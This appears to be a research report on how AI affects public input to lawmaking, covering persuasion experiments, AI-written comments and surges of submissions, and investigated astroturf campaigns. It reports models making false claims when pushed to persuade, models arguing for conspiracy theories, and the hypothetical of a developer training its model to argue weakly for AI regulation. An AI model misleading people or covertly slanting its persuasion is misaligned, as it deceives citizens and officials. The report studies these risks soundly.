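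This was an easy test for the model, though. Weiss had thrown out about half of the comments reviewed. The workers had no particular knowledge of Medicaid and spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, so agency staff might have done better. Weiss told the agency about the experiment on the first working day after the consultation closed and withdrew every comment, so nobody knows whether they would have affected the decision. The model had learned from earlier comments, so it mostly repeated arguments that officials had already seen. Its invented personal stories would have been more of a problem, because an official might have treated them as evidence.

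*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (Kreps and Kriner, Brookings, 2023) describes an experiment in which the researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote the others after training on the students' work. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues. The researchers compared reply rates, reasoning that a busy office would not answer a message that looked robotic.

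Overall, the reply rates for the two kinds of letter differed by only about two percentage points. The rates were almost the same on guns and health. On education, the AI letters got slightly more replies, though the difference could have been chance. They got fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by about four points at most. Some legislators later explained what had made them think AI had written a letter, such as a writer named Rebecca Johnson being described as a single father.

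A reply is weak evidence of influence. Offices answer many letters without acting on them, and staff may send the same stock answer to everyone who writes about guns. The experiment also compared GPT-3 with undergraduates, whose letters may be less convincing than those of a constituent with a real problem. Still, it showed that in 2020 legislators' offices were nearly as likely to answer a machine-written letter as a student's. Someone who sent a thousand such letters could therefore take up a lot of staff time, whether or not the letters changed anyone's mind.

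Both experiments are now out of date as measures of AI writing ability. Newer models rarely make mistakes like the one about Rebecca Johnson, and the DOCKET results suggest that style is now the easy part of the imitation. Missing detail is a better clue that a letter is fake. Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to look for specifics about the district or state, although a campaign with a good mailing list could add those too. They also expected officials to rely less on letters and more on polls and town meetings. That would reduce the influence of genuine letters as well as fake ones.

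### Changing minds in conversation

A persuasion effect is the average change in a stated attitude that a message or conversation causes. Researchers measure it against a control group, usually in percentage points. If people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, an effect of 10 points means the average rating was 10 points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

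A team from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities ran some of the largest experiments of this kind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who had started out opposed.

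People's ratings moved by about 10 points when they talked to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, compared with about 7 when they only read a 200-word message from the same model. Letters to legislators and comments to agencies are more like the 200-word message, so the conversation figures probably overstate how persuasive AI can be through those channels.

AI can also shift opinions about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to the paper's abstract, the resulting shifts in preference were larger than those researchers usually find for video adverts. Lin and colleagues also found an effect on opinions about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic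 drugs, which is especially relevant to lawmaking because voters decide ballot measures themselves. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and a Nature Asia press release (2025) cautioned that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

Campaigns and lobbies already employ people who are good at persuasion, so AI adds more if it is more persuasive than they are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several groups of people, including competitive debaters and professional canvassers, in experiments with 6,923 participants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of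 up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

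AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, and no individual persuader did reliably better than AI. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the human groups.

None of these groups consisted of lobbyists, and everyone was typing to a stranger, whereas a lobbyist often already knows the official. Nobody argued against the AI in these conversations either. In a real dispute over a bill, the other side would be talking to the same people, perhaps with the help of the same model.

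### What made AI more persuasive

AI's persuasiveness depends mainly on how much information it gives. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions, including telling stories, appealing to moral values, and asking open questions and listening. The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

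Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. Larger models were more persuasive, by roughly 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method did much less for models developers had already trained extensively.

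A frontier developer can train its own model in ways that outsiders cannot see or copy, which would help it if it lobbied for itself. But a small group could get quite close to a leading model's persuasiveness using free software and a set of past conversations. Persuasion technology alone gives neither the developer nor the small group an obvious lasting advantage, although the richer side can still pay to reach more people.

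The contest with human persuaders also supports the explanation based on information. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Coaching produced no statistically detectable improvement, and AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers then made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

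With these limits, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. The researchers could not tell why this correlation holds. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

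The same limits made AI seem 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. An operator who wanted a chatbot to pass as a volunteer might therefore have to give up much of its advantage. Written comments involve no such trade-off, because recipients don't expect a 20-page submission to be written in real time.

### The cost in accuracy

AI also made more mistakes when it made more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, but when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points. In such conversations AI made about 22 claims, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

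The inaccuracy was probably a by-product and not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People were also poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants felt lied to. Errors could also favour one political side, since models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, according to Nature Asia.

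If audiences can't spot false claims, true arguments may have no advantage over false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Belief rose by 13.6 points when GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version gave much the same result, so its safeguards made little difference.

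A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments sharply reduced the rise in belief, to 4.6 points, while arguing against conspiracies worked about as well as before. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it after setting out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. A lobbyist can do the same in a brief that contains no false statements, and checking each claim separately would not reveal the problem.

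In the last of the four experiments, Costello and colleagues compared newer models that had their ordinary safeguards in place and permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

A developer's training decisions can therefore determine which causes its model helps. In this case the result was good for accuracy. But a company could use the same control to train its model to argue weakly for strict AI rules, and people who used that model to write to their representatives might not notice. None of these experiments tested whether any company has done so.

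### How long the effects last

Much of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the first of the 2025 experiments. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the shift in voters' preferences lasted for more than a month.

The contest with human persuaders had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

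Lawmaking is slow by comparison. The FTC's rule on fake reviews took 21 months from first notice to final text, so one conversation at the start would have had little effect left by the end. Anyone using AI to sway public opinion would have to do it just before a vote or keep repeating it. Influence over a first draft can last longer, because the wording can remain after the person who wrote it has changed their mind.

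### From opinion to action

Politicians notice letters, petitions and donations more readily than private opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied such actions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. A model spent about seven minutes encouraging participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To count as having signed, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second, than in a control group that talked to AI about something neutral.

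The methods that changed opinions were not the best at getting signatures. Giving people information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase among eight strategies. Getting them to plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the methods raised it by 23.7. Across combinations of model and instructions, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it. They compared only 15 combinations in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

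The effect on opinions was mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the effect on signing was mostly among those who did. This makes AI useful for a mass comment campaign even if it changes nobody's mind, because an organisation could use a chatbot to get quiet supporters to write to their representative. Checks designed to catch fake senders would not stop these people, since they would be real constituents with sincere views, and it isn't obvious that they should be stopped.

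In the contest with human persuaders, AI was also better at raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

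People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe privately. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation. After AI argued against the theory, the share of people who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When AI argued for it, the share rose by at most about 9 points, even though private belief had risen substantially. The posts were mock-ups because the researchers did not want to spread false claims, but the result suggests that some people whom AI misleads would keep the new belief to themselves, which would reduce that belief's influence on politicians.

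### Why officials may respond differently

Of these experiments, only Kreps and Kriner's email study tested officials, and it measured their replies. The persuasion experiments used paid volunteers, who did not have to justify their answers in court or at the next election.

Knowing more about an issue also seems to offer some protection. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is small, and even the second group were ordinary members of the public. A specialist who has worked on air-quality rules for ten years might be much harder to persuade, though a new legislator facing a first bill on AI might not be.

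Officials also hear from both sides. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants who had talked to a model that promoted a theory then talked to one that corrected the first model's false claims. They ended up believing the theory less than they had at the beginning. A well-informed opponent could likewise correct false claims made to a legislator, if such an opponent exists and gets a hearing. There may be nobody to do this when only one company has noticed an obscure clause.

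Reaching people is also difficult. Participants in these studies were paid for their time, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a lobby group's chatbot. If a group persuaded 1% of a district's adults to do so and moved each of them by 10 points, average opinion in the district would shift by a tenth of a point. A lobbyist could reach everyone on a 30-member committee, but committee members are the people most likely to have staff, experience and competing advice.

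A better experiment is feasible. Researchers could recruit legislative aides or agency staff, give them a realistic draft rule and randomly vary whether the industry brief, the consumer brief or both came from people working with AI. They could then record which provisions the staff recommended changing and how many false claims they caught. Repeating this with ten times as many submissions and the same deadline would test the effect of flooding staff with submissions as well as persuasion.

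## Surges of AI-written submissions to governments

Nobody has yet run that experiment on agency staff, but public bodies in many countries have reported receiving more or longer submissions and blamed AI. The largest collection of these reports is a dataset of 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues published in August 2026.

### What counts as agentic flooding

Their definition of agentic flooding counts ordinary chatbots that search the web as AI agents, so it covers someone who asks ChatGPT to write an objection and pastes it into a council's website.

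A chatbot that tells people about a benefit they had never heard of increases the number of claims, while one that drafts complaints tends to make each complaint longer. Of the 84 cases, 76 involved more complex requests and 50 involved more requests, with 42 involving both. In 34 cases, requests became more complex without a reported rise in number, and in only eight did the number alone rise. An agency that tracked only the number of submissions could easily miss the increase in complexity, which was the more common problem.

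To find the cases, Schmitz and colleagues had a language model search the web for services that AI might be flooding, across 12 countries and 13 areas of government. It suggested 2,288. A service entered the dataset only if it met three criteria:

- There was a specific and plausible way for AI to make requests to that service cheaper.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation. Rising figures were not enough without an official statement or another good source.
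- A government source, or a reputable outside one such as an established news outlet, had publicly attributed the change to AI.

A human reviewer checked every case before including it. Fewer than one in 25 of the suggested services met all three criteria, and the requirement for a public attribution to AI excluded more than either of the other two. The remaining 84 came from 11 of the 12 countries. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outsiders did in the other 26.

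In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text. The true share may be lower, because officials can often recognise AI writing, but a form with short fields looks much the same whether a person or AI filled it in.

### Why the dataset cannot show that AI caused the surges

Officials often find it hard to judge whether AI caused a backlog, because backlogs also grow when a law changes, the economy weakens or an agency loses staff. Some officials may also prefer to blame AI rather than admit that their office was badly run.

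Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to account for independent mistakes in many countries, services and types of source. But officials in different countries may have read the same news stories about AI, so the mistakes need not be independent.

Yearly figures exist for only 25 of the 84 cases, and some of those figures began rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The dataset also has no comparison group, because it includes only services where someone blamed AI for a surge. It therefore cannot show how many similar services had no surge, or had one for other reasons. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no causal claim and do not estimate how common flooding is, though they think they have probably undercounted it.

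A stronger study could compare services that accept free text with similar services that use fixed forms, before and after 2022. If AI writing caused the surge, demand should have grown faster for the free-text services. Researchers can also examine the submissions. Schmitz and colleagues cite Shah and Levy (2026), who found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share of US federal court cases that people bring without a lawyer, and in the length of those cases. This fits the AI explanation well, but it is a trend over time rather than an experiment.

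Even so, officials are unlikely to have been wrong in all 58 cases. AI has almost certainly added to the workload of some public bodies, but nobody knows by how much.

### Consultations compared with courts and benefits

Most of the dataset has little to do with making rules. About 61 of the 84 cases concern public services or the courts. Of the other 23 or so, ten are complaints to regulators and roughly 13 involve public participation or freedom-of-information requests.

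Schmitz and colleagues single out three cases of public participation: comments on environmental impact assessments in Germany, consultations on local development plans in the UK, and the consultation on Japan's national energy plan. In all three, submissions became more numerous and more complex. The German and Japanese authorities responded partly by dismissing submissions in batches. None of the three was about regulating AI.

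| Type of request | Examples in the dataset | What officials have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on a plan or project | German environmental assessments, UK local plans, Japan's energy plan | Consider the arguments, and answer repeated ones together |
| Court claim or legal objection | German social courts, UK civil claims, Dutch property valuations | Decide each case |
| Benefit claim | Brazil's temporary disability benefit | Check each person's evidence |
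| Information request | Australian freedom-of-information requests | Search for records and reply to each person |

The more severe surges were in the courts and in disputes over property valuations. Some of Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and social insurance, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. Claimants have a strong reason to file because they may win money, though there is no evidence that AI has improved their chances.

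The court figures are a poor guide to most consultations, because people who comment on a national energy plan usually have much less to gain than court claimants, and a ministry can give one answer to a thousand people who make the same point. The figures may be more useful for predicting how a company would respond to a proposed rule that could cost it millions, since it would have as much reason as any claimant to submit a very long document.

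### The campaign for a go-kart track in Sydney

A planning dispute in Australia shows where the work in a large consultation comes from. Hyper Karting runs an electric go-kart track on the fifth level of a car park in Moore Park, Sydney. Its five-year temporary approval was due to expire in 2026, and it asked for two more years. The City of Sydney refused because of the effect on parking, according to Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back*. The operator then applied for a review, asking to stay open until July 2028, as Planning Alerts' *116 Lang Road Moore Park NSW 2021* records.

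The operator also appealed for support on social media. Supporters sent 3,682 submissions with help from AI, according to *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026), a post for RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that promotes public participation. The city's previous record was 800. Almost all the submissions backed the track. Together, the submissions totaled 345,000 words, and the operator boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read them.

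The 45-day estimate is too high for reading alone. The average submission was about 94 words long, and at 240 words a minute, one person could read all 345,000 words in 24 hours, or about three working days. The estimate allows about five and a half minutes for each submission, which would be reasonable if staff also had to log each one, remove personal details, sort it by topic and summarise it. The workload would then depend mostly on the number of submissions rather than their length.

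At the same rate, one person would have needed about ten days for the previous record of 800 submissions. The council could get through the 3,682 submissions in about 11 days by assigning four people, but those people would have to leave other work.

Extra staff would help less with a surge in complexity. If a page holds 300 words, a single 4,000-page letter to a German court contains 1.2 million words, more than three times as many as all the Sydney submissions combined. Four people could split the reading, but someone would still have to understand the whole argument.

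The council could also save time by reading a random sample, which works well for measuring opinion but badly for finding evidence. From 400 of the 3,682 submissions, it could estimate the share in favour to within about five percentage points. But if only one submission contained an important fact about parking, the sample would have only an 11% chance of including it.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed. The track has had more than 500,000 visitors since it opened in 2021, according to Surry Hills News, so the surge would have required submissions from fewer than one visitor in 100. A popular business with a large online following might have beaten the old record without AI. AI most likely led some people to send a submission when they would otherwise only have liked a post. The operator organised the campaign openly, so it was a mass comment campaign but not astroturfing.

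The city's Local Planning Panel was due to decide a review on 6 May 2026. City of Sydney's *Section 8.2 Review of Determination* marks the item as determined but doesn't give the result. Either result would be weak evidence about whether large numbers of submissions influence decisions. The panel might have approved the track because of new evidence on parking, or refused it because agreement among thousands of customers cannot settle a question about parking.

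### Whether the number of comments changes decisions

Another planning case in Sydney suggests that one well-placed submission can matter more than hundreds of others, though nobody has reported a role for AI in it. A proposed data centre in Lane Cove West drew 374 submissions, a state record for a project of its type, and only nine supported it. But In the Cove's *Goodman Data Centre Under Pressure After Mass Public Submissions* (2026) judged that the most consequential one came from Sydney Water, the public water utility, which asked the planning department to defer its assessment until a separate study was finished, probably in late 2026. The department needs information that the utility has, and would find it hard to approve the project without dealing with its request.

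The most detailed evidence on this question comes from *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), which examined 70,075 comments on 36 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings between 2010 and 2022. Fan and Yao used a language model to split each proposed rule into separate requirements, such as a deadline or a duty to report emissions, and to identify which comments addressed each one. They then compared the proposed and final rules to see whether the agency had kept, revised or dropped each requirement. Two people checked a sample of the model's matches between comments and requirements and mostly agreed with them.

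The EPA revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. The difference may not be due to the number of comments, because the comparison mixes different rulemakings. For example, the agency might revise 80% of the requirements in a controversial rule and 40% in an obscure one, regardless of what commenters wrote. If the controversial rule drew most of the comments, requirements with many comments would still have a higher revision rate.

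When Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rulemaking, those with many comments had 1.54 times the odds of being revised. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a large one.

Comments in the sample addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed requirements, or 5.6%. Even if the EPA revised all 684, about nine in ten of its revisions were to requirements that those comments did not address. The agency had other reasons to change its text, including White House review, its own technical work and the threat of lawsuits.

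However, the sample probably understates the importance of comments. More than half of all comments to the EPA consisted only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 of these. Organisations often send their detailed arguments as attachments, so the sample likely omits many of the comments with the best chance of changing a rule.

Whether comments supported or opposed a requirement made little difference to how often the EPA revised it. The agency revised 62.3% of the requirements with at least one opposing comment and 68.3% of those with at least one supporting comment, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Fan and Yao conclude that the agency was not simply counting opinions for and against. That is probably right, but their measure records only whether the text changed, not whether it moved towards what commenters wanted. An agency could revise two groups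 of requirements at the same rate while weakening one group and strengthening the other.

Form letters allow a more direct test of whether the number of comments matters. About a third of the comments that addressed a specific requirement belonged to groups of nearly identical letters. When Fan and Yao counted each group as a single comment, the gap in revision rates did not shrink, so the extra copies do not explain it. All of these comments were submitted before campaigns commonly used AI to reword their letters.

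### Which commenters get changes

Much of the earlier research found an advantage for organised interests. Fan and Yao cite a 2006 study by Yackee and Yackee in which only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. They also cite Costa, Desmarais and Hird (2019), who found signs that some types of commenter had more influence than others on how the EPA used science in its rules on hazardous air pollutants.

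The EPA audit does not clearly confirm this advantage. Fan and Yao looked at 115 heavily commented requirements that the agency had either lightly edited or changed in substance. Organisations had written most of the comments on 13 of the 15 lightly edited requirements (87%), but on only 57 of the 100 changed in substance. At first sight, organisations got the smaller changes.

This result is fragile. Only 15 requirements were lightly edited, so a few different labels would change the percentages considerably, and the pattern was unclear within individual rulemakings. Fan and Yao also had to infer from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it. Under a stricter method, organisations were in the majority on only four of the requirements, too few for a useful comparison.

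Fan and Yao think the inequality arises before the agency reads anything. Everyone has the same right to comment, but a person needs time and expertise to find the relevant clause, work out its consequences and propose a change before the deadline. AI could help with all three tasks. A tool that found the relevant clause for a residents' group would probably help the group more than one that wrote a thousand letters for it.

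A mention in the final rule is also a poor sign of influence. Love (2026), whom Fan and Yao cite, studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no corresponding change to the rule's text. An agency may cite a comment only to show a court that it read the comment. A campaign that counted these mentions to measure its influence would therefore overestimate it.

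Together, these studies suggest that the substance of submissions influences US agencies more than the number does, though nobody has measured either effect precisely. The studies do not cover legislators, who have more reason to pay attention to numbers.

### Delay and distortion

A surge of submissions can delay a decision by using up staff time, or distort its outcome. If one person spent 45 working days on a surge like Sydney's, that would add about two months to a rulemaking. The FTC's rule on fake reviews took 21 months, so a two-month delay would be inconvenient but probably would not stop a rule like that. A larger team could shorten the delay.

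More complex submissions could delay a US rule for much longer, because the agency has to answer each significant new point. As an invented example, suppose 3,682 letters make the same three points, while 50 AI-drafted briefs each raise 20 different ones. If staff can answer four points a day, they could answer the letters in less than a day, but the 1,000 points in the briefs could take them 250 working days, or about a year. Many of those points would probably be too weak to need a full answer, but staff would have to read them to find out.

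So far the strain on governments has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but judged this modest compared with the strain from earlier mass comment campaigns. They think governments can stop most floods of submissions with simple measures such as fees and submission limits, though these would reduce public access somewhat. Most of the people in their cases were acting in good faith. The organised hostile campaigns they describe sent large numbers of information requests or challenges to voter registrations, and did not try to slow down a rule.

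Distortion is harder to detect. Officials might mistake an organised minority for the general public, particularly if some of the names are false, as has been alleged about a campaign over air-quality rules in Southern California. They might also overlook a good argument among thousands of weak ones, or throw out real people's comments when they dismiss a batch that looks automated. The batch dismissals in Germany and Japan saved time, but Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how many useful comments were discarded.

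In the US, distortion can also lead to more delay. If overloaded staff miss a significant comment, an opponent of the rule can point to it in court, and the judge may send the rule back to the agency. A company that wanted this could bury its best objection in a long document, although it would risk losing the chance to persuade the agency.

Delay helps whichever side prefers the current rules. Opponents of a new AI rule benefit from delay even if they eventually lose the argument. When an agency wants to repeal a rule, the rule's supporters are the ones with a reason to flood the agency with comments.

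## Investigated campaigns and incidents involving public bodies

When officials report a surge of AI-written submissions, they often cannot say who organised it. In a few cases, prosecutors, journalists or campaigners have tried to find out who was responsible, whether the people named as senders knew about the messages, and whether AI wrote them. The last two questions are separate, because a campaign can forge letters without AI or use AI to help people express their real views.

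### Net neutrality comments before language models

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadband, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

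The US Federal Communications Commission received fake comments both for and against its 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules. More than 8.5 million supported repeal and came from a $4.2 million campaign by Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast. A 19-year-old student in California used automated software to submit another 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules. Investigators could not trace a further 1.6 million that also favoured keeping them, many of which gave addresses outside the US.

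Broadband for America hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketing. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, the companies were supposed to attract commenters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, they made up the comments and signed them with real people's names without their consent. One company took its names from a stolen database posted online.

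The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But investigators criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. In May 2021, more than three years after the FCC had repealed the rules, three of the lead generators agreed to change their practices and pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the campaign had cost.

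The fake comments probably did little to change the FCC's decision. Fakes in favour of keeping the rules outnumbered fakes against them by about 800,000, and the FCC repealed the rules anyway. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had voted against the rules in 2015 and proposed the repeal before the comments arrived. But according to the industry's internal documents, the aim was to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover". Such cover would make the repeal easier to defend, even if he had already made up his mind.

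An agency also has little reason to expose fake comments when doing so would cast doubt on its own decision. Fortune (2018) reported that Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who voted against the repeal, accused the FCC of "hiding what it knows about the fraud in our record".

The industry paid about 49 cents for each fake comment, while the machine-written comments in Weiss's Idaho experiment two years later cost less than ten cents each. Fake comments were therefore already cheap before anyone used a language model to write them, and a model mainly adds varied wording.

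### 20,000 emails about air-quality rules in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that manufacturers would have had targets for selling electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% by 2036. They would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

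The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had organised the emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the campaign in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview published by Campaigns and Elections. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database and had sent the agency personalised messages instead of form letters. The campaign produced about one email for every 25 people contacted, a plausible rate for a genuine campaign. Agency staff amended the rules partway through, so CiviClick ran a second round, which produced three times as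 many emails as the first.

Klink did not answer when *Los Angeles Times* reporters asked who had paid. Their investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reports that Klink is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies. The firm's clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This connection is a good reason to ask whether the gas company paid, but it is not proof. The firm has more than 100 clients, and Klink also runs a separate business.

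#### What the checks found

Agency staff noticed oddities in the emails, according to Takemura. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names.

The agency then contacted 172 of the named senders. Five replied: two confirmed sending a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not a random sample, because someone surprised to learn of an email in their name may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers sending it. Some people may also have clicked through a form and forgotten about it. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

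Three people knew nothing about the emails sent in their names, which casts doubt on Klink's description of the campaign as "real emails from real voters". CiviClick denies sending any email without the sender's consent.

The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker. The *Los Angeles Times* first suggested that it had, based largely on CiviClick's advertising. Clevinger has since denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that agency staff found the emails' wording and metadata suspicious, but did not establish that AI had written them. CiviClick could have personalised the messages with AI, or with ordinary software that combines ready-made paragraphs.

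Campaigners for the rules call this astroturfing, which means presenting an organised or paid campaign as spontaneous public opinion. The term could be accurate even if AI played no part and every sender agreed, because nobody has said who funded the emails. Twenty-two state and local officials called for a formal investigation, according to *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica. Prosecutors can demand CiviClick's records, which could show who agreed to send a message and how the company wrote it.

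#### Why nobody can show that the emails caused the vote

Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and people inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink and CiviClick had a commercial reason to claim credit. The insiders' account is more persuasive because they know how unusual 20,000 emails are, but they could not know how each board member would have acted without the emails.

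The board was under a lot of other pressure to vote no:

- Bill Essayli, the region's top federal prosecutor, had warned the board of a legal challenge if it adopted bans or penalties on gas appliances. In 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.
- Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count. This probably mattered to the board members who also hold local elected office.
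- Southern California Gas and its allies had encouraged mayors to write letters and testify, and had spread misleading information about the rules, according to Takemura.
- About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online. Many of those opposed were worried about the cost of new appliances and the strain on the power grid.

On the day of the vote, the environmental law group Earthjustice blamed an "aggressive misinformation campaign" by industry (*Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*). If that is right, the emails were part of a much larger effort, and the board might have rejected the rules without them.

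The emails would probably have had to change at least two votes to decide the outcome, although Clevinger boasted of winning "by one vote". If only one of the seven opponents had switched sides, the vote would have been tied 6–6, and a tied motion normally fails.

The board members' own records might provide better evidence. If they showed that two members had planned to vote yes, then changed their minds after reading the emails and before Essayli's warning, that would be a strong sign of influence. Nobody has published such evidence. The emails may also have given members who already disliked the rules a way to defend their votes, as the broadband industry hoped its comments would.

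After the vote, the board sent the rules back to a committee. It has not reversed its decision despite doubts about the emails, and when Takemura wrote in 2026, the agency had set no date for reconsidering the rules.

### Other disputed letters

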